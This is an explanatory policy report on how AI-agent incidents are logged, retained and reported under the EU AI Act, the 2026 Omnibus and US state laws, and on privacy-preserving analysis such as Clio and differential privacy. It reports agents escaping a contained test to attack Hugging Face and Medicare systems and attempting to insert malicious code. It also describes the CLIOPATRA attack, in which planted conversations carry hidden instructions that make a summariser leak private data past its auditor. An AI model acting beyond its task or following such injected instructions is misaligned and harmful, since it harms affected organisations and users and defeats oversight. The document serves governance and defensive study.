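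Investigators should first preserve the credentials, account names, server addresses and exact times that can connect the parties. These records identified the source of the Hugging Face attack, and the affected service may delete its copies quickly. Full transcripts come next, because they showed the agents' probable motive at Hugging Face and the wider set of actions at AISI. The most damaging gaps were the missing times of individual actions at OpenAI and the lack of any alert from the portal itself in Australia. Investigators should also secure the record of who received each warning and what they decided, because agents' transcripts are unlikely to contain it.

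Even a long published report can't replace these records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the independent one as 91, but someone who reads both still can't check whether METR missed a false entry. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) similarly criticize incident databases that rely on public information for leaving out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

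Public accounts also change. OpenAI later added to its account that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. He argues that such corrections are healthy if they are dated. He is right, because a company that waits until it is certain may wait as long as OpenAI did with Medicare. But outsiders can judge a correction only if the original logs still exist. In August, a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Companies would have to start preserving records before they know about an incident, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the one in Australia.

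## What must be recorded, kept and reported under current rules?

OpenAI and AISI had logs to search in the summer of 2026 mainly because they had chosen to keep them. Laws can separately require companies to create records, to keep them, and to hand them over or report what they show. A company can meet one of these duties and fail another. For example, a bookkeeping agent might log every payment but delete the log a week later, or an operator might store its logs for ten years but tell nobody about a serious accident.

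The EU's AI Act includes recording, retention and reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, but these have barely begun to apply. In the United States, a few state laws require reports from the largest developers, but no federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their agents.

### From logging to reporting in the EU AI Act

The Act puts most of the work on the provider, normally the agent operator, and gives the user organisation fewer duties.

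| Duty | Article | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create logs | 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| Explain the logs | 13 | Provider | Instructions must describe how to collect, store and interpret them |
| Keep logs | 19 and 26 | Provider and user organisation | At least six months, for logs under their control |
| Hand over logs | 21 | Provider | On a reasoned request from an authority |
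| Collect performance data | 72 | Provider | Throughout the system's life, under a written plan |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | Provider | Within 15 days at most, sooner for the gravest cases |

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the log must record events that help show when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the user organisation monitor its operation. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, have a minimum list, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

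Providers therefore have a lot of discretion. A tool call that rejects a job applicant clearly matters for these purposes, but a provider could argue that the agent's written reasoning doesn't. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. Many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody really exercises. A log might show that a manager clicked "approve" without showing whether she had opened the applications. Investigators would want to know that, but Article 12 doesn't mention such records, and no authority has yet had to decide whether its purposes implicitly require them.

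According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, user organisations must keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. This limit matters for agents because a customer whose agent runs on the provider's servers may have no logs to keep. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

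A six-month retention period would have been long enough for the Medicare case, in which OpenAI contacted the Australian agency 83 days after its agent broke in. It would be too short for a hiring agent whose bias emerges over several years, unless the provider accepted that the system's purpose requires a longer one.

Under Article 21, providers must give an authority access to the logs they control if it makes a reasoned request. Authorities don't receive these logs routinely. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from customers. Providers must include their plan for doing this in the system's technical documentation, but the article doesn't require them to send the results to an authority at regular intervals.

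### Serious incidents and near misses

Article 73 is the main exception, because it requires the provider to contact the authority without waiting for a request. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, has two parts. There must be an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and it must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

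- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the user organisation becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A user organisation that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

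Parts of Article 73 would have helped in the incidents of 2026. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, whereas OpenAI waited 29 days to give the Australian agency a full account. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, which protects some of the evidence that a hurried repair can destroy.

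Article 73 does not require providers to report near misses. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) states that the Act contains no reporting obligation for mere "incidents". If a recruitment agent tries to reject every applicant over 55 and a manager notices in time to stop it, the provider need not report it under Article 73. A regulator that needs such cases to set a rule must find them another way.

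Other reporting laws overlap with the AI Act. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, financial companies already report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, and they must file an additional report under the AI Act only for AI incidents involving fundamental rights. A bank whose lending agent crashes would therefore report under financial law, while discriminatory loan refusals would also come under the AI Act.

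### What did the 2026 Omnibus postpone?

Articles written before July 2026 often give the wrong dates. For example, Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the rules for high-risk systems become enforceable, though it mentions that a delay was being negotiated. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made that delay law and entered into force on 27 July.

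The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 19, 21 and 26. These sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and user organisations. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

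Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them by name. They have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they seem to have nothing to apply to yet, because both concern providers of high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not started to apply. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. If a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act covers it only after its design changes significantly on or after that date. An authority that wanted an incident report about a recruitment agent in December 2026 could therefore hardly rely on Article 73. The deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, 2 September 2027, also makes more sense if the monitoring is to start that December.

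Under Article 111, a provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged can keep selling it to private employers after 2027 without meeting the logging duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption for private sales gives companies a reason to launch early, though agents rarely stay the same for long. A new underlying model or set of tools might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus gives no test for this, so providers and authorities may well disagree.

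### A recruitment agent, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker advertises for a workshop manager in spring 2028. It uses a recruitment agent that a software company launched in January 2028. The agent reads 300 applications, rejects 280 and passes 20 to the owner. One applicant, rejected on 10 April, suspects that the agent marked her down for her age.

The rules require a log because filtering job applications is a high-risk use under Annex III and the software company launched the agent after the new start date. The company might claim the exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, but that would be hard to defend because the agent rejected 280 applicants before the owner saw a name. The log must allow the software company and the furniture maker to spot risks in how the agent works. A file that recorded only "280 rejected" would hardly do that. It is less certain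 whether the log must also contain the agent's reason for each rejection.

The software company must keep the log until at least 10 October 2028, six months after the rejection. If the furniture maker downloads a copy, it must keep that copy for at least as long. An applicant who hears about a pattern of age bias in November could find that both companies have lawfully deleted the evidence.

Several parties may want to see the log, but their rights differ.

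| Who | What they can obtain | How |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Logs that the software company controls | A reasoned request |
| Body enforcing equality law | Information kept under the Act, where its work requires it | Through the market surveillance authority |
| The Commission's AI Office | Information, access to the system and an order to retain data | Only if the agent's provider, or a company in the same group, also built the model |
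| The applicant | An explanation of the decision | From the furniture maker |

The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act for most AI systems, has the most direct route to the information. The Omnibus requires the authority to help the equality body without undue delay and, where necessary, to request the information from the provider or user organisation. The equality body also keeps any power it has under other laws to approach either organisation directly.

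The AI Act gives the applicant no right to see the log. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, she can complain to the market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of the decision. The Act also requires the furniture maker to tell her that it is using a high-risk system. But the explanation comes from the furniture maker, which may know little about how the agent ranked people, so the quality of the explanation will depend on what the software company logged and made available.

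Other suppliers may hold some relevant records. The amended Article 25 requires the software company to have written agreements with the suppliers of its model, tools and services, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the agent checks applicants' qualifications through a free and open-source MCP server, the server's author has no such duty to help.

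### Why a coding agent can escape these duties

The furniture maker also uses a general coding agent to maintain its online shop, and the agent deletes the customer database. Maintaining a shop's website is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act does not require anyone to log the deletion or report it under Article 73, even if the damage is severe. A log very probably exists, since coding agents need one to work through long tasks, but the operator could delete the log the next day without breaking the Act's retention rule.

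Many agents are not high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Help Net Security tells developers of agents that "Your agent is probably high-risk", which is true of the uses it lists, such as scoring credit applications. The EU generally requires no logs for agents used in software engineering, although that field has produced most of the public evidence about agents.

A general agent can also become high-risk without any change to its software. Suppose the owner gives the coding agent a folder of applications and tells it to pick the best five. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the furniture maker could become responsible for the logging of a product it didn't build. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one, but the Omnibus keeps an exception for a provider that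 has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider that includes this in its terms could leave the twelve-person workshop with legal duties it has no practical way of fulfilling.

### Developers of general-purpose models

Companies that build general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Since August 2025, they have had to keep technical documentation of their models. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. None of these rules requires model developers to log what customers' agents do. A developer may be unable to reconstruct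 a customer's session, as Anthropic's difficulty in linking API requests shows.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from model providers, evaluate their models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. When the Commission requests information, a provider can only supply what it has recorded and kept.

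The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. This includes Claude Code, but not the bookkeeping agent if its operator buys a model from someone else. These companies may refuse a simple request from the AI Office but must comply with a formal decision. The AI Office can also inspect premises in the EU, order access to a system and require a company to retain data and documents. Companies that refuse to comply with such measures risk fines, which for some refusals grow each day.

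The power to order retention comes close to what an investigator needs in the hours after an incident, but it covers only data needed to assess compliance with the Act. A coding agent outside the high-risk class has few obligations under the Act. The AI Office could justify an order to keep data on whether the agent tells people that they are dealing with an AI, but it would have more trouble justifying one for the complete logs from the night the database disappeared.

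It is even less clear whether the Act covers incidents during development. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what was meant to be a contained test. A developer could argue that such a test is exempt development work, and an authority could reply that the test stopped being contained when the agents entered another company's systems. The argument for exemption is stronger if the model has never been on the market, but outsiders also know least about a model at that stage.

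### Did the EU plan for incidents with several agents?

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 wrongly assumes one system causes an incident through a single event. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices without explicit coordination, and a cyberattack Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group divided its work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. Anyone who examined only one price change or one task could have found nothing to report.

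The draft defines causation more broadly than this criticism suggests. The law firm Freshfields notes that an AI system's output can require a report even if it contributes to harm through a human decision or a downstream process, as long as the use was intended or reasonably foreseeable. Suppose the recruitment agent gives an applicant a false score and another company's agent uses it to reject him. The recruitment agent's provider might have to report this even though the other agent made the final decision. Under Recital 155 of the Act, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, providers' monitoring should also include interaction with other AI systems where relevant.

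The criticism is strongest where no provider sees enough to suspect that its system played a part. If five recruitment agents learn from one another's rejections, each provider's log may contain only reasonable decisions based on outside information. Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose explicit wording about interactions, which would help a provider that already has suspicions. Providers without suspicions would still have no reason to report, and the authority would have no reason to request all five logs. The proposal for confidential reports from users, researchers and whistleblowers may be more useful here, because an applicant or a careers adviser can notice a pattern across employers.

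Better guidance would not bring the article's examples under Article 73. Fuel pricing is not on the high-risk list, and higher prices don't fit easily into any of the four kinds of serious harm. The attack with Claude involved a general-purpose model, and A&O Shearman points out that, under the draft, general-purpose models with systemic risk fall under Article 55 instead. The EU would have to amend the Act to make providers report algorithmic price rises under Article 73.

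The binding duty is in Article 73, and the Commission's guidelines explain how to apply it, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues also describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one, so the criticism holds only for the draft. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, the Commission still has time to add examples with several agents before providers need to use the guidance.

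### Reporting in the United States

As of September 2026, the United States had no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to an overview by the broadcaster CNA. Older laws apply to some incidents, depending on their consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

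An agent's behaviour can be alarming without meeting any of these conditions. If an agent escapes from a test, enters another company's network and copies code, the incident may involve no personal data and cause no public company a material loss. CNA concludes that a developer that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

State laws on advanced models fill part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law also requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses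 an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Most of the incidents that California defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category applies even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Binding rules rarely cover near misses like this. The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's July test was designed to measure hacking skills, so the exclusion might not have applied, but the company could still dispute that the agents' conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A coding agent that deletes a shop's database would fall far below the threshold.

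From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Both laws require developers to report incidents, but neither sets a general retention period for the logs of customers' agents.

Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion, so it would apply to the recruitment agent. An applicant in Chicago would learn that AI was involved, but the notice would not include the agent's log or the reason it rejected her.

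Congress was considering wider duties in September. CNA describes one bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would instead create a "duty of care" under which the Secretary of Commerce could seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. The reporting bill would produce more information about near misses. Under the duty of care, the Secretary could learn what a company had done to prevent them, including whether it kept usable records, but much would depend on how often the Secretary asked.

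### What counts as a control incident?

Federal agencies have issued voluntary advice. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance with partner agencies in five countries for organisations that adopt agents. It recommends limiting what agents can access and monitoring them continuously. On 16 October, CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST published practices that deal more directly with agents that exceed their instructions, mainly during training and evaluation.

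The October practices use the term "control incident". Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* paraphrases the definition as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The July attack on Hugging Face appears to fit, because the agents were highly capable and nobody had instructed them to leave the test. A bookkeeping agent that pays a forged invoice would not fit, because a fraudster steered it. An agent that pays the right supplier twice by mistake would probably not fit either, because it stayed within its task.

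The definition does not depend on harm. AISI found no damage from its agents' actions, but the attempt to put malicious code into a public project would probably still count. An authority that received reports of control incidents could therefore learn about near misses that Article 73 leaves out. But it would miss many ordinary accidents, including expensive ones, because an agent can do great damage while following its instructions.

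To apply the definition, an investigator has to know what the agent's task was. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. If its account also allows orders, a permissions log would make a purchase look legitimate, and only the original instruction would show that the agent wasn't allowed to make it. The words "significant" and "highly capable" also require judgment, so two companies could classify the same event differently.

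According to Eurasia Review, the practices recommend that organisations notify affected parties, preserve evidence, share appropriate information about the incident and check that they have contained the agent before resuming work. In the Medicare case, this would have meant warning the Australian agency and keeping the records of the run. A developer that ignores the advice faces no penalty unless one of the narrower state or federal duties also applies.

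## Can the data be collected without exposing users?

A log that lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did also describes the people it worked for. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Existing privacy protections work fairly well for statistics on common uses of agents but badly for rare uses, which are often the ones a regulator most needs to find.

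### What a log gives away

The furniture maker's bookkeeping agent searches the company mailbox for invoices. Its log could also record an employee's sick note, a customer's complaint and the timber supplier's discount. The employee and the supplier never chose to use an agent and may not know that one reads their messages.

Agent logs can also contain passwords. *Soei* (2026) examined one developer's work with coding agents over five months and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were the developer's own instructions. In the rest, the agent had repeated the string in a message or put it into a tool call. Agents also pass sensitive details to other companies. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) found that many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process US social security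 numbers through third-party tools. The same number could then be in the logs of both the agent operator and the tool provider.

Company secrets are also at risk. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a collection of agent logs for studying failures, warns that such logs can expose proprietary logic. The furniture maker's standing instructions might include the highest price it will pay for oak, which its supplier could use in negotiations.

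Tool calls can reveal personal information even when the conversation is deleted. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, invented 1,000 people with 17 personal attributes each. Agents used real tools to carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them. Four language models then tried to infer the attributes from the tool calls alone. They got 26 per cent right, compared with 18 per cent when they guessed without seeing any calls. When the models could link one person's four tasks, they got 33 per cent right, or between five and six attributes per person, compared with about three from guessing.

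These gains are modest, and the models almost never recovered exact identifiers (35 correct answers out of 16,000). But four tasks are far fewer than an agent might do for someone in a year. The users were also synthetic, and a model wrote their tasks from their profiles, so real logs could reveal more or less. Most of the useful evidence came from the tools' inputs and results, not from their names or order. An operator could delete the inputs and results, but an investigator could then see only that the agent made a payment, not who received it.

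### Data protection law and contracts without logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a log if someone can connect it to a person. A company must have a specific purpose for collecting such data, collect only what that purpose requires, restrict who can see the data, and delete or anonymise them when it no longer needs them. People can also ask for a copy of the data about them. A legal duty to keep logs can justify keeping them, but the furniture maker would need a separate justification to use the same logs to rate how quickly its bookkeeper approves invoices.

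The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) summarises three criteria for anonymity from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. The data must not contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, be linkable to information held elsewhere about the same person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Removing the names from an agent's log will rarely be enough to meet these criteria. For example, a payment of €2,318.40 to a particular sawmill at 4.37 p.m. is probably unique, and the sawmill knows who made it.

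Contracts can go further than the law. Chan and colleagues describe promises to provide model access without logging and to keep a business customer's data within its own cloud account. Zheng and colleagues report that OpenAI retains chats for up to 30 days but offers a Zero Data Retention option for its API. Contracts that prevent records from being kept protect users very well, because the provider then has nothing that others could steal or demand.

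Privacy protections also leave gaps in the evidence. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. The system excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, even from safety investigations. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to sign these agreements, so a developer's statistics may omit some of the highest-stakes uses.

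A regulator may still find a log elsewhere, because the contract binds only the company that signed it. The bookkeeping agent's operator could buy a model service that keeps no logs and still store every invoice itself.

### One company with a view of everything

Suppose the furniture maker's owner has a personal agent that books her medical appointments, writes to her lawyer, sends donations and plans her travel. If she did these things herself, the clinic, the law firm, the charity and the airline would each know about one part of her life, but the agent's operator knows about all of them. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes agents' activities easier to monitor than people's, and that governments or operators could abuse this for excessive surveillance. A government could also ask the operator for a list of everyone whose agent had donated to the same charity, without first suspecting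 any of them.

Monitoring through compute providers could reach even further. A few companies dominate the compute market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their users would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at one of these companies could also give criminals access to the data. Compute providers see little of their customers' content today, so much of this danger would come from new rules requiring them to inspect it.

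Visibility rules can also strengthen the largest operators. If banks and websites accepted only agents from certified operators, people would have little choice but to use one. A certified operator could then log far more than necessary without losing many customers. It might also offer nothing useful to someone who speaks a less common language.

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this. Governments could begin with voluntary standards and support free, open-source identifiers, so that people could run their own agents and still use services that require identification. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Rules could apply to businesses before private individuals, or only to dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Restricting the rules to dangerous tools seems the most dependable option, because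 it leaves most of daily life outside the system and doesn't rely on anyone's good behaviour. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards would do little about malicious users.

### Collecting less without losing the evidence

An operator can collect usage figures separately from the content of users' work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that always records the number of sessions, the length of tool calls and the amount of text processed, but keeps prompts and tool inputs only for users who have opted in. Each record has a consent marker, and the system removes the content if the marker is missing, even when a program is still running with an old setting.

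Usage figures like these may be enough for a regulator choosing priorities. But the regulator can't use them to explain an incident involving someone who didn't opt in, and a person planning fraud is unlikely to opt in. The system also records figures for each user, so they still show who was working and how much.

Another approach is to filter secrets out before storing anything. The filter in *Soei* left no strings that matched its patterns for passwords and keys. A password that looks like an ordinary word could still get through.

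Removing names and numbers from logs after collection can make the logs less useful while still leaving users identifiable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran synthetic workflows in which an agent sometimes returned the wrong customer's records. To repair this fault, an engineer needs to know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not who that customer is. The researchers produced 15 versions of each log, then measured how many faults a repair program could fix and how often a matching program could identify the customer.

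| Version of the log | Faults with a correct result after repair (of 210) | Customer identified by matching (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Common identifiers replaced with placeholders | 140 | 225 |
| Measurements and statistics only | 115 | 0 |
| Statements such as "no record belongs to the requested customer" | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that stay the same within one run | 210 | 0 |

The placeholders prevented the comparison that the repair program needed, but left encoded copies of identifiers in places such as notifications. For the forged invoice, an investigator could learn that the account that received the payment differed from the one on the supplier's real website without seeing either account number.

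The zeros in the table are a best case, because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym method for the same identifier formats that the matching program looked for. Even so, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 versions was used. When Xu and colleagues removed certain counts from the version with comparison statements, this attack failed and the original program could still make every repair. An operator should therefore test whether someone who already knows a few facts about its customers can identify them in a redacted log.

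### How Clio summarises a million conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers study patterns of use without reading the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions, such as what task the person wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. The system turns the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
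3. It discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. These limits are its aggregation minimums.
4. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again leaving out private information.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Clio then groups the clusters under broader headings. A researcher might see what share of conversations concerned overdue invoices, but not which firms were behind on payments. Tamkin and colleagues count information about a 15-person business as private, so information about the twelve-person furniture workshop would also count as private.

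In a check on 5,000 real conversations, Clio produced no clusters that contained private data. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, it assigned the correct broad topic 94 per cent of the time. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, a small number of authorised staff can read flagged conversations, although Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the system gives employees no access to raw conversations. For this use, Anthropic also turns off the aggregation minimums and the final check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. In one such investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation.

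### An attack that uses the minimum

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the minimum cluster size meant to protect users. The attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which illness that person discussed with a chatbot. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that mention the same age, gender and symptom. Clio will then publish the cluster only if the victim's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that tell the summarising model to name the illness.

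Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats mixed with real chats from a public dataset. In their headline result, the attacker could confidently extract the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases with Qwen models, but Clio's instructions were written for Claude. With Claude models, the attacker could make a confident guess in 17 per cent of cases, and those guesses were all correct.

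The attack also gets harder as the number of conversations grows. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against Claude models in 26 per cent of cases among 1,000 conversations, but in only 2 per cent among 100,000. A successful attack would still be serious for the person concerned.

The failure of the final check is more worrying, because this step is meant to catch what the others miss. Across all the models, the attacker extracted a disease from 163 clusters. The AI auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible privacy score. The same method extracted access keys from 56 of 100 requests to build an app, which are closer to what coding agents handle. Each request included an instruction to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the leak easier.

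Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London audit the data from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Given two weeks, the team couldn't identify any users from the published clusters, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially as a result. It considers it impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because the attacker would have to do so before knowing a study's question or dates, and random sampling would have to select them. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, the attacker would need to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample.

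Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals may be able to create conversations on that scale. The Imperial team's audit used data that Anthropic had already collected, so it provides little evidence about this attack. It does provide good evidence that an outsider who only reads the published clusters would struggle to identify anyone.

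### Differential privacy, one call at a time

Clio's protection depends on a language model recognising what is private. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the published result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E:

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

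ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, apart from δ. Someone who reads the result can therefore learn very little about whether that record was included.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a count, with δ equal to zero, by adding random noise. The noise is centred on zero, and its scale, which is also its average size, is:

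scale = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one protected record or person can change the count. A single tool call changes a count of calls by at most 1, so with ε at 0.5 the noise scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. About 95 per cent of the time, the published count will be within 6 of the true one, a difference that hardly matters if agents made 40,000 payments.

But noise that hides one call doesn't protect a customer who makes many. Suppose a district reports about 40 calls a week to a debt-advice service. If the furniture maker's agent makes 1,000 calls in a week, the published figure jumps to about 1,040. Noise of about 6 won't hide that jump from a neighbour who has heard that the workshop is in trouble. To protect a customer who may add 1,000 calls, the sensitivity must be 1,000 and the scale 2,000. The noise will then often be in the thousands and will hide the district's usual 40 calls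 too.

This matters more for agents than for most other products because agents make so many calls. Sessions in the GitHub logs of Richards and colleagues averaged 46 calls, and at that rate a customer would reach 1,000 calls after about 22 sessions. The table shows the effect on different counts when ε is 0.5.

| What is counted | Who or what is protected | Scale | Usual error (95% of the time) |
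|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | One call | 2 | Up to 6 |
| All calls, at most 1,000 per customer | One customer | 2,000 | Up to about 6,000 |
| At most 20 calls per customer | One customer | 40 | Up to about 120 |
| Customers who made at least one such call | One customer | 2 | Up to 6 |

An error of 6,000 would barely affect a national total of 40 million calls. For smaller groups, a regulator could count customers instead of calls, which protects each customer with little noise. It would then learn how many firms let agents make payments, but not how many payments they made. Limiting the number of calls counted per customer is a compromise, but it undercounts the heaviest users. Repeated reports also weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports at 0.5 give a total of 6, so one customer's data could change the probability of a given set of results by a factor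 of up to e^6, or about 400.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The system, developed at Google, adds noise when it forms clusters and measures their size, and drops clusters that appear too small. It then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts. A language model writes the summary from only the most common keywords, so a password in a conversation can't reach the summary unless it is on the list.

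In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, all of the attacker's confident guesses against Clio were correct. Against Urania with ε at 25, only 15 to 51 per cent were correct, depending on the model. The formal guarantee at that setting means almost nothing, since e^25 is about 72 billion, but the noise still helped in practice. With ε at 50, every confident guess against the Qwen version was correct. *CLIOPATRA* recommends the approach of *Urania*, but the two papers share an author, Kairouz.

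Google has since used Urania to study what people ask its image tools to make. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those made without differential privacy. Annamalai and colleagues, citing the same original study, say that Urania loses substantial information, for example about which topics it covers. Both can be true, because a summary of a common topic may read well even when less common topics are left out.

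Urania also protects each conversation separately, so someone who has 300 conversations gets much weaker protection, for the same reason as the customer with 1,000 calls.

### Finding rare uses

Suppose 12 of the 200,000 firms that use bookkeeping agents have started paying a fraudster through forged websites. A payments regulator would want to know about these firms more than about the others, but a rule that reports only groups of at least 50 customers would leave them out. Adding noise could easily make the count of 12 appear as 7 or 17, and a system that drops small groups might not show it at all.

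Better software can't remove this conflict. Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would be almost as likely without any one customer's data, so the result can't also reliably reveal that one customer did something dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's decision to turn off the minimums in safety investigations also suggests that privacy protections make individual misuse harder to find.

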